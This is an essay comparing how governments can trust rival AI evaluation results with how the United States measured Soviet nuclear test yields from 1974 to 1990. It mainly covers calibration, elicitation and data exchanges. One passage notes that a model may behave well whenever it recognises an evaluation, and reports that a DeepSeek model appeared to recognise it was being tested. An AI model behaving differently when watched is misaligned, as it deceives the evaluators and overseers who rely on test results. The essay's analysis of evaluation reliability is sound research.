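# Trusting a Rival's Test Results: Arms Control Data Exchanges and AI Evaluation

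## Why a rival's test results are hard to believe

Institutes in China and the United States test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and publish what they find. Neither government has much reason to trust the other's findings. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar difficulty with nuclear weapons. From the 1970s onwards, each made technical claims that the other wanted to check. In time they did this by measuring explosions from abroad, exchanging records, running experiments together and inspecting each other's sites. That experience is the closest precedent for the Chinese and American governments, which are now in talks about AI.

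In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested 18 AI models, eight of them Chinese, against two thresholds: a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. No model crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence. An official at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, has to decide how much to trust that finding. It could mislead even if the laboratory was honest, because its staff may have used weak prompts or easy tasks, or tested a version of a model that the developer has since replaced.

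A reader in Beijing has the same problem. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, at which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest American models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. Moonshot's engineers might reasonably ask whether two Western governments tried as hard with the Chinese model as with the American ones.

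### What an AI evaluation is, and what outsiders cannot see

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, whose results the evaluator reports as scores or findings. In the Kimi K3 case, the evaluators chose a version of the model and a set of tasks, which were 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Evaluators of this kind usually also connect the model to a scaffold, a program that lets the model issue commands and read the results. They limit how much text the model may process and score each attempt by a fixed rule.

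The score therefore depends on the whole test setup. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a rate of harmful outputs is not a property of the model, because changing the prompting, the scoring rule or the sampling changes the rate even when the model stays the same. An outsider who sees only the score normally does not know four parts of that setup.

A reader may not be able to tell exactly which model version each test used. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group. Fangcun ran its tests from 4 to 25 October 2026, but DeepSeek didn't release that version until 17 October. The earlier tests were probably comparison runs on older versions, but a reader would need the test logs to be sure.

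Evaluators also keep questions secret, often for good reasons. A developer who has the questions can train a model on them, and questions about biological weapons could help someone build one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder case, in which OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions in a published biology test into open-ended ones. This made the test harder, and the scores are useless for comparison unless the change is well documented.

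Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and training to bring out a model's full ability. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and testers can switch this reasoning on or off. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published evaluations, found that only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models disclosed which setting the testers used.

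Finally, outsiders do not see the runs that a report leaves out. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten. A model with a true success rate of one in ten has about a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, so another careful team could have run the same test and reported that Kimi K3 cannot complete the attack. A team that wanted to hide the capability could have reported the same thing by leaving out the one successful run.

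McCaslin and colleagues wrote a checklist that would close much of this gap. It covers the exact version, the number of test items, a sample item, the elicitation methods and the number of runs. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, they propose that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, which would then vouch for it. This helps readers who trust the institute, but a rival government may trust the institute no more than it trusts the developer.

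### Four questions to ask of a reported result

Test data are authentic if the scores came from the stated model in the stated test and nobody has altered them since. A table in a published report is not evidence of this by itself. Even an honest table can combine scores from different sources, as when Shanghai AI Lab took some of its general-capability scores from an existing leaderboard instead of running the tests again. The simplest remedy is to repeat the measurement. CAISI did this in its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), reproducing the developer's own result on a set of advanced science questions. It could do so because the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. CAISI wanted to rule out mistakes in its own set-up, but the match is also decent evidence that DeepSeek's number was genuine. A foreign institute can't repeat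 the measurement this way for a model that never leaves the developer's computers.

Did anyone calibrate the instrument? Calibration means fixing how an instrument's reading relates to the true value by measuring something whose value is known. For a test that found nothing, the thing to know is how often the test would have found the ability had it been there. Kaur gives the arithmetic. Let q₁ be the chance that one run brings out the harmful behaviour if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance if its risk is acceptable. After n independent runs with no harmful result, a reader should multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by

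[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a single clean run cuts the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, it cuts them by only a third. Clean results are weaker evidence when the harm is rare. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, then multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is very weak evidence. The same test set works well for more common harms. If the dangerous model misbehaves once in 100 prompts and the acceptable one once in 200, 458 clean prompts cut the odds tenfold.

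A reader cannot do this calculation without q₁, which can be estimated by running the procedure on a model known to have the ability. The Kimi K3 assessment used American models for this. They reached the top level on about half the tasks, so the test can evidently detect the ability. But UK AISI and CAISI ran those models with their safeguards switched off, and the public versions have them on, so a Chinese institute with ordinary customer access could not repeat the calibration.

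Question format and a model's ability to recognise tests can also distort a calibration. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test, and that results from one version do not reliably predict the size of the gap. Kaur's formula assumes that runs are independent, but if a model behaves well whenever it recognises an evaluation, a thousand clean runs may all have the same cause. Fangcun warned of this problem in its own results, because the DeepSeek model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

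A declaration can be incomplete even if everything it states is correct. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about equal to American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them non-public, it performed like one released eight months earlier. The choice of tests could produce this gap even if nobody falsified a number. CAISI fixed its own list of tests before seeing any results, which guards against selective reporting on its side.

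Often a rival has published no test results to examine. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and could match a published safety result to only 31 of them. Only nine had one by launch day. The companies may have run tests and kept the results private, as the American government has also done. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release and that the results then sat inside the government.

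Completeness is the hardest of the four to establish from outside, because a sceptic can rerun a reported test but not one that nobody has mentioned. Even invited auditors struggle with it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) rank audits in four levels by the confidence they can support. They judge that an audit lasting a few weeks, with remote access to the model, would miss any intentional concealment. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels, which are meant to catch deliberate deception, not yet feasible.

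A rival's test results may no longer hold for the models now in use. Shanghai AI Lab's first report covered models available by 10 July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated it for models available by 31 January 2026, and none of the update's 13 models had appeared in the first report. Its February summary still described models as consistently failing at hacking tasks that need long-range planning. By July 2026 the best American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The tests differ, so the two results do not measure a trend, but an official who relied on the February summary in July would have been badly out of date. Many published evaluations do not state when the tests were run. Gringras and Salahshoor found an explicit test date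 in only 18.4% of full-text papers.

A model can also change after release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further, and that harmless-looking training sometimes weakens them by accident. The developer cannot recall the weights. Open weights therefore let a foreign institute check a result, but they also shorten the time for which it can rely on a reassuring result about safeguards.

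### Declarations, national technical means and data exchanges

In arms control, a declaration is a state's formal report to other states of its own holdings, sites or test results. National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, which it uses to check another state without that state's help. A data exchange is an agreed transfer of technical records between parties, such as the yields of past tests (the energy each explosion released), the geology of a test site or the flight data of a missile.

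In arms control, a state's own monitoring and the data its rival hands over support each other. A seismometer in Norway can register a Soviet explosion, but the strength of the waves depends partly on the rock around the bomb, so records of the site's geology make the reading more useful. Satellites can count missile silos to check the number a state has declared. Monitoring from outside is much less help with software. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that one state cannot reliably learn from outside what computations another is running, and that most checking of AI will need the other side's cooperation.

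Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews how states checked their main nuclear agreements. Six arrangements matter most here:

- **1968, IAEA safeguards.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in this year. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure it on site and look for signs of undeclared facilities.
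- **1974, Threshold Test Ban Treaty.** The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold no underground weapon test above 150 kilotons, that is, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), this was the first time the two agreed to share data from their testing programmes. Ratification had to wait until December 1990.
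- **1976, Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty.** The same two states extended the limit to explosions for civil purposes, such as excavation.
- **1991, START.** The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty cut their long-range nuclear forces. Each side declared the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other checked with satellites and inspections.
- **1996, Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.** It would ban every nuclear explosion, but takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not. A worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations supports it.
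- **2010, New START.** The United States and Russia set lower limits and again relied on declarations and inspections.

### Keeping a rule and believing a measurement

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which states assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Verification in this sense determines whether the other side has kept the rule. Someone deciding whether to believe a measurement instead wants to know how large the quantity is and how far off the figure may be.

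Arms control required both detecting nuclear tests and measuring them. A state policing a total ban on testing must find out whether an explosion took place and whether it was nuclear, but the size hardly matters. Under a limit of 150 kilotons, it must measure the yield, and American experts argued for years over whether Soviet tests had exceeded that limit. A crude estimate would have been enough to show that a 20-kiloton test complied, but near the limit, a judgment about compliance was only as reliable as the instrument's calibration.

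The problem in AI evaluation is mostly one of measurement. China and the United States have not agreed on any limit to what a model may be able to do, so neither has such a limit to verify the other's compliance with. They have scores and findings instead, and Shanghai AI Lab's yellow and red lines are thresholds that its own researchers chose. Establishing whether a model's true success rate at a hacking task is 2% or 20% takes more than one observation, whereas a single proven violation can settle a dispute about a ban. The difference between those two rates may matter a great deal to whoever has to defend the network.

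An AI developer's motives for skewing results are also less clear than those of a state testing nuclear weapons. A state accused of breaking the 150-kiloton limit had an interest in low yield estimates. An AI developer wants high scores for capability and low scores for danger, and in cyber security the same ability counts as both. A foreign reader therefore cannot assume that a developer's figures err in one direction and adjust for it.

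## Measuring Soviet nuclear tests from abroad, 1974 to 1990

Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States had to judge whether underground explosions in Kazakhstan were larger than 150 kilotons. Its seismometers were outside the Soviet Union, often thousands of kilometres from the test site, and the Soviet government had announced the yields of only a few tests.

In *The Politics of Verification*, a critical history of the dispute, van der Vink and Paine (1993) write that stations throughout the world readily detect an explosion of 150 kilotons and identify it as nuclear. The 150-kiloton limit probably owed more to American weapons plans than to seismology. The head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. The Soviet Union carried out about 278 underground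 explosions between April 1976, when both sides began to observe the limit, and ratification in 1990, and American analysts had to estimate the yield of each.

### From a seismogram to a yield

The first wave to reach a distant station is usually the P wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. A seismologist measures the largest swing in its first few seconds and calculates a magnitude:

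mb = log(A/T) + C

A is the height of the swing from peak to trough in nanometres, corrected for the instrument's magnification. T is the length of one cycle of the wave in seconds, and C corrects for how the wave weakens with distance. The logarithm is to base 10, so a magnitude one unit higher means a swing ten times as large.

A single station's reading is unreliable because local rock can focus or scatter the seismic waves. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives a typical standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units for single readings. Correcting for each station's known peculiarities cut this to between 0.1 and 0.15, and analysts then averaged results from many stations.

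The second step turns the magnitude into a yield:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the averaged magnitude and q is the yield in kilotons. Analysts find the constants A and B (this A is not the amplitude above) by plotting magnitude against yield for explosions of known size. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and kept the resulting constants secret. The last term allows for differences between test sites in how well the rock carries seismic waves. Most of the argument over Soviet compliance was about the size of that term.

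### Hot rock under Nevada

The Nevada test site lies in a geologically young region that tectonic plate motion is still deforming. The upper mantle, the layer just below the Earth's crust, is unusually hot there and may be partly molten, and it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that lets the wave through with little loss. A bomb in Kazakhstan therefore produces a stronger signal at a distant station than an equal bomb in Nevada. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula without correction overestimates the size of Soviet explosions.

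This had also happened with an American test. In 1965 the United States set off LONGSHOT, with an announced yield of 80 kilotons, on an Alaskan island without hot mantle beneath it like Nevada's. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the true figure, as van der Vink and Paine recount.

The official constants are secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a formula for large explosions in Nevada:

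log q = 1.25 mb − 4.95

In the form used above, this is mb = 3.96 + 0.8 log q. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2. Without any correction, log q is 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80, which makes the yield about 630 kilotons, or four times the limit. If the cold rock adds 0.45 to the magnitude of every Kazakh explosion, the corrected magnitude is 6.2 − 0.45 = 5.75, and the yield is about 173 kilotons. The table gives the yield for several sizes of bias, and also for a magnitude of 5.8, typical of the largest Soviet tests just after the limit took effect.

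| Assumed bias (magnitude units) | Yield at magnitude 5.8 | Yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 kt | 631 kt |
| 0.20 | 112 kt | 355 kt |
| 0.35 | 73 kt | 230 kt |
| 0.45 | 55 kt | 173 kt |

An error of only 0.1 in the bias changes the yield by about a third.

Seismologists could estimate the bias without Soviet help. The most useful method relied on Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot mantle. Evernden and Marsh compared P waves and Rayleigh waves from 33 Soviet explosions. With the uncorrected Nevada formula, the P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the Rayleigh waves did. Correcting for a bias of 0.45 made the two estimates agree for Semipalatinsk, as did a correction of 0.35 for the other Soviet site, on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

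Hot rock also slows waves down. For decades, Soviet bulletins had listed the arrival times of earthquake waves at a station in Semipalatinsk, and the delays suggested a bias of 0.45 there as well. A third technique, using the mix of frequencies in the signal, reportedly gave 0.35, with a possible error of 0.1.

These findings were open to dispute. An explosion can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock, which adds earthquake-like waves and distorts the Rayleigh-wave reading. Evernden and Marsh saw no evidence that this had seriously affected the large Semipalatinsk tests. But Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, had helped to discover the bias in the early 1970s and was defending his own work. Later researchers have agreed with him on the principle. In *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat*, the physicist David Hafemeister (2007) treats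 a separate bias correction for each test site as routine.

### The "factor of two"

In the 1970s, American officials put the uncertainty of a seismic yield estimate at a factor of two. By the usual convention, this means that if a bomb's true yield is 150 kilotons, 95 out of 100 measurements will fall between 75 and 300. Over half will fall between 118 and 190, and about one in 40 will be 300 or more.

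The Nixon and Ford administrations thought this was good enough. They reasoned that they would notice a long series of tests above the limit, and that the Soviet Union would gain little from a single undetected test. The standard they accepted was looser than what "a factor of two" later came to mean, because the original factor of two described a 90% range, and the equivalent 95% range is a factor of about 2.5.

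By 1987 Pentagon officials were describing the same uncertainty as a loophole. Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators on test limits, told two Senate committees that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have, "with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons", or as low as 75. The 95% applies to the whole range from 75 to 300, and the chance that a 300-kiloton explosion will measure 150 or less is under one in 40. A senator could easily have concluded instead that a 300-kiloton test would almost certainly pass as legal.

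The Office of Technology Assessment called the testimony misleading. It calculated that the chance of two 300-kiloton tests both measuring 150 kilotons or less was about 1 in 1,600, and the chance of three doing so was about 1 in 64,000. A government planning to cheat would also have to consider that a 300-kiloton test is as likely to measure above 600 as below 150. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan raised this at one of the hearings. Milo Nordyke, who directed verification work at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, agreed that a 300-kiloton test could well look like 450 or 500.

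The odds of one in 1,600 make the seismologists' case look stronger than it was. The study multiplied one in 40 by itself, which is valid only if the errors in the two measurements are independent. Random errors are independent, but an error in the bias correction is systematic and shifts every estimate the same way. The same study attributed most of the uncertainty near 150 kilotons to systematic error, because nobody had calibrated the Soviet site. If the American correction had been too large and the Soviet government had known it, Soviet scientists could have repeatedly tested somewhat above the limit. Barker's sentence was therefore based on a legitimate concern, though it was still misleading.

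Combining different kinds of wave reduces the random part of the error. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor K, the factor for their average is

F = exp(ln K / √Z)

For K = 2, this gives 2.0 with one method, 1.6 with two and 1.5 with three. Each added method helps less because the error falls only with the square root of the number of methods.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, combined three seismic estimates of yield for Nevada tests, based on P waves, Lg waves (which travel trapped in the Earth's crust) and the seismic moment (a measure of the strength of the source). Separately, the estimates had uncertainty factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13, while a weighted average of the three had a factor of 1.33. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that most seismologists expected a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 for large explosions in Kazakhstan. Calibrating the site with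 explosions of known yield would reduce this to about 1.3, so that 95 out of 100 measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 115 and 195 kilotons.

### The charges of Soviet violations

As soon as the two sides began observing the 150-kiloton limit in April 1976, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the American monitoring network, reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data indicated.

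Van der Vink and Paine attribute the choice to the panel's wish to be fairly sure it was not underestimating Soviet yields. Evernden and Marsh are more critical. They write that the adopted figure was 0.2, although evidence at the time supported at least 0.40, and that the government never gave its reasons.

By the published formula, an analyst who subtracts 0.2 when the true bias is 0.45 will measure a legal 150-kiloton test at about 308 kilotons. If the true bias is 0.35, the result is still about 231 kilotons. The panel had good reason to worry about missing a violation, but it let that worry influence the measurement itself. It could have reported its best estimate with a margin of error and left the president to decide how much risk to accept. Anyone who took the resulting yields at face value would see violations in tests that kept to the limit. The government raised the correction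 several times over the following decade as evidence accumulated.

President Reagan made the accusation public in a message to Congress on 23 January 1984 (Reagan Library, 1984). He expressed less certainty about it than about two other charges, writing that the Soviet Union "is violating" the ban on biological weapons, had "almost certainly" violated the treaty on missile defences, and "is likely to have violated" the yield limit. He repeated the charge in messages of February 1985 and March 1987, which the Reagan Library also holds. In the U.S. Government's *NSDD 161*, an internal directive, officials conceded that the pattern of Soviet testing was ambiguous and that verification was uncertain, but held that the evidence from 1984 confirmed the finding.

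One of the administration's arguments was that the magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests rose from about 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after 1976, which suggested that the Soviet Union had first obeyed the limit and then stopped. The strength of this argument depends on the bias. With a bias of 0.2, the yields in the table above rise from 112 to 355 kilotons, which would be a flagrant breach. With a bias of 0.45, they rise from 55 to 173 kilotons, which looks more like a move up to the limit. The magnitudes may also have risen simply because the Soviet Union moved its large tests from Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan.

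Officials also argued that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory, only extrapolations from tests in other rock. Outside government, the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* made the same argument in 1984, calling any figure for the bias "at best an educated guess". That was too dismissive of several lines of evidence that agreed on a large bias, but the objection had merit. LONGSHOT proved that the Nevada formula could be wrong for tests in cold rock, but it could not show how wrong the formula was in Kazakhstan.

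If the treaty had been ratified, each side would have handed over the yields of two past tests for every geologically distinct area, but neither could have checked the other's figures. If the Soviet Union had declared 100 kilotons for calibration tests that were really 150, American analysts would have underestimated every later test at that site by a third. This was probably the administration's best argument. It proposed using CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave on site with a cable buried near the bomb.

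The administration also thought violations now mattered more. Barker told Congress that most Soviet intercontinental missiles carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, smaller than those of 1974, so an illegal test at 300 to 450 kilotons would be militarily useful.

William Burns, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a House committee in June 1988 that the aim was to verify Soviet compliance "beyond reasonable doubt", and that the United States could not yet do so. He said this was why the administration called Soviet violations "likely". Van der Vink and Paine object that he was treating uncertainty as evidence of guilt, and judging by these words they are right, because a measurement too crude to rule out a violation cannot establish one either. Burns did refer to "the totality of evidence", which may have included secret intelligence. But a Defense Intelligence Agency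 review panel had concluded that seismic evidence was the most reliable basis for estimating Soviet yields.

### The 1988 study and the agencies' interests

A May 1988 study by the Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number came out above the limit. All the Soviet estimates fell within the 90% range expected if no test had exceeded 150 kilotons. If a country tests at the limit, some readings will be above it whatever instrument is used. If measurements are uncertain by a factor of two, twenty tests at exactly 150 kilotons have a 92% chance of producing at least one reading of 225 kilotons or more.

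The study compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit. Police don't write a ticket for 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone, and by that standard it would take a measurement of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation was likely. The treaty's negotiators had expected such problems, and both governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

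Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, had argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987) that Washington generally overestimated Soviet yields. The study included calculations by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest Kazakh explosions from 1976 to 1986. Using a bias of 0.35, they found P-wave yields between 140 and 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Adding Rayleigh waves, where available, lowered the average to 150. Sykes's group had chosen 0.35 to make the two kinds of wave agree, so their agreement is partly a result of that choice and not strong confirmation of the estimates.

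Evernden and Marsh used a larger correction, 0.45, and still estimated an average of about 175 kilotons for five large tests. They accepted that each test might have been somewhat over the 150-kiloton limit, though a larger bias or local rock conditions could also explain the result. Two groups of critics who both rejected the government's case therefore differed by about 25 kilotons on the largest tests. This difference was small compared with the government's error, but large enough to affect whether a test at the limit was judged legal.

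Administration witnesses told Congress that the study was "flawed". The House Foreign Affairs Committee asked them for technical evidence and received none. Its chairman then added an unusual foreword to the published hearing, calling the charges unsupportable.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the institutions responsible for deciding whether test limits were verifiable also opposed further limits, and exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban. They have some good evidence. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 American seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, while officials complained that seismologists had no Soviet data. The administration also raised the standard of proof to a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for CORRTEX, though a factor of two had been adequate in 1974. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post,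 wrote in 1988 that some officials welcomed time spent on monitoring techniques irrelevant to a full ban because it helped delay one.

Paine and van der Vink were not neutral either. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned for a test ban, and van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists that was installing stations in the former Soviet Union. Van der Vink had also directed the 1988 study, so their article cannot count as independent support for it. The study's advisory panel included Sykes, but also staff from the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories, though the panel did not necessarily endorse the conclusions.

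Within the US government, agencies' views on Soviet compliance did not simply follow their institutional interests. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that six agencies split evenly that year on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought it had. The State Department, the CIA and the Department of Energy disagreed. The Department of Energy took this position even though it ran the American test programme, which a complete ban would have ended. Statistical studies at Livermore, one of its own laboratories, had found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit. The CIA had already concluded that earlier yield estimates were too high and adopted a method that lowered them,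 as Gordon (1986) reported in the New York Times.

Reagan broke the tie in favour of the charge. Hafemeister believes the process was politicised to relieve the pressure on Washington to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. This is the view of one participant, whose department had lost the argument. But it fits the record better than the idea that every agency with a stake in testing distorted the data, because technical staff in several such agencies read the seismic evidence much as the outside critics did. Political interest seems to have mattered most in deciding how to treat the remaining doubt and which agencies to believe when they disagreed.

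The Bush administration softened the charge in February 1990, in its first report to Congress on Soviet compliance. The report no longer described violations as "likely", and stated only that "past evidence suggested" that a number of tests had exceeded the limit. Van der Vink and Paine point out that this wording left open the possibility that the Americans had misinterpreted the evidence. Hafemeister attributes the change to a better allowance for geology and to on-site measurements at Semipalatinsk in 1988, though he thinks the seismic evidence should have been enough.

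### How far distant stations could go alone

The United States measured Soviet tests remotely with instruments it owned or could choose, so it did not have to worry that Moscow had altered the readings. The Soviet government also could not leave a test near the limit out of the record. But the network lacked calibration, which more or better stations abroad could not fully provide.

Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, showed that distant seismometers could rank Soviet tests by size very precisely. They studied 96 presumed explosions at Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk site where the Soviet Union held its largest tests after 1976. Groups of seismometers in Norway and West Germany, more than 4,000 kilometres away, had recorded Lg waves from many of them. For the 35 best-recorded explosions, the magnitudes from the two groups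 matched to within about 0.03 units after the researchers allowed for a constant difference in scale. They took magnitude to rise by 0.9 units for each tenfold increase in yield, so 0.03 units corresponds to a difference of about 8% in yield.

Ringdal and Marshall needed at least one explosion of known yield to convert the ranking into kilotons, and the open literature discussed only one at that site. Soviet engineers had set it off on 15 January 1965 to blast a crater for a reservoir. Soviet researchers had published a rule that the crater's radius is 51 metres multiplied by the yield in kilotons to the power 1/3.4. The radius was 204 metres, four times 51, so the yield was 4 to the power 3.4, or about 111 kilotons. All the other yield estimates in the study were scaled from that figure, so if it was 10% too low, they were too.

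Even a correct yield for one explosion would not have calibrated the whole Shagan River site. Ringdal and Marshall found that P-wave magnitudes ran about 0.15 units higher in the south-west of the site than in the north-east for explosions with the same Lg magnitude. Their formulas give a yield almost 50% larger in the north-east for the same P-wave magnitude. A single bias correction for Kazakhstan was therefore a simplification, and analysts needed to know where on the site each bomb had exploded. Washington and Moscow were then negotiating, and the talks offered validated yields for future explosions at Shagan River. Ringdal and Marshall looked to these yields to test their method and, if necessary, correct it.

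## Exchanged test data and joint experiments, 1986 to 1990

In 1989 Ringdal and Marshall had only one publicly discussed Soviet yield to work from, although Washington and Moscow had agreed fifteen years earlier to exchange such figures. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's original *Protocol* (1974) required each side to give the other:

- the coordinates of its test sites and of each geophysically distinct area within them
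- the geology of those areas, including the rock's density, porosity and water content, the speed of seismic waves in it and the depth of the water table
- the location of each new weapon test, after it had taken place
- the yield, date, time, depth and location of two tests in each distinct area, for calibration.

The yields of the calibration tests had to be as close as possible to the 150-kiloton limit and no smaller than 15 kilotons. Neither side had to set off a bomb just for calibration. If a side had only one suitable test in an area, it could supply the second set of figures later.

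Roland Timerbaev, who represented the Soviet Foreign Ministry in the talks, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007) that the two delegations agreed on the text in about three weeks. Until then, information about the test sites had been secret. He was struck by how similarly the two sides' specialists understood the technical problems. The Soviet defence agencies had first wanted a sliding scale, with one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. The delegation set this proposal aside, partly because it would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

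The protocol made the data exchange conditional on ratification, and the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990. Van der Vink and Paine write that President Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban instead. The Reagan administration then refused to ratify it without better verification. That position was partly circular, since ratification would have given the Americans calibration data, although they could not have checked them. The protocol also called for each side to show the other its data before ratification, so the ratification condition does not fully explain the delay in exchanging data.

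The two governments finally exchanged records in June 1988, under a separate agreement for a joint experiment. Judge Gawthrop (1991), in *Lawyers Alliance for Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Energy*, describes the records as seismic, geological and other data on five explosions between 1978 and 1987.

### Three stations in Kazakhstan

By then American seismologists had been working near the Soviet test site for two years, without their government's sponsorship. The idea came from Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. Cochran (2026), in *Thomas C. Cochran Oral History*, recalls that he first wanted to put seismometers around the Nevada test site to detect small American tests that Washington kept secret. He realised nobody would pay for a project that seemed to favour the Soviet Union, and a colleague suggested putting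 seismometers in both countries.

Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet testing in 1985 and challenged Reagan to do the same. The administration answered that nobody could verify the moratorium. In May 1986 Cochran presented his plan at a workshop in Moscow, and on 28 May the NRDC signed an agreement with Evgeny Velikhov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to Cochran, Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed. When the Americans arrived in early July with 20 tons of equipment, officials would not let them travel to the test area. Cochran and Velikhov then signed a memorandum stating that recording weapon tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research", and the team was allowed to go.

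The first station began work on 9 July. By the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes their design. The stations stood on granite, and Soviet crews drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep to isolate the most sensitive instruments from surface noise. Together, the instruments were to cover vibrations from 100 cycles a second down to one cycle an hour. An early recording of a seismic event 626 kilometres away contained clear signals up to at least 30 cycles a second.

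Seismologists wanted these high frequencies because they help distinguish a small nuclear test from an earthquake or a mine blast. They might also expose decoupling, in which a state sets off a bomb in a large cavity to weaken its seismic signal. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987), a published talk, cites a calculation that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a one-kiloton limit even against decoupling. Early data from Kazakhstan were consistent with the calculation's assumptions. Charles Archambeau, one of the scientists behind the calculation, was also the project's chief technical adviser.

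The stations could not record the Soviet tests that the two governments were arguing about. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and insisted that the stations shut down for each test. A military official flew to each station a few days beforehand, and staff switched off and sealed the instruments under an agreed procedure. The Americans had trouble getting back to restart them, and in the first weeks the stations were off about half the time. However, the NRDC received advance notice of tests that Moscow had not previously announced.

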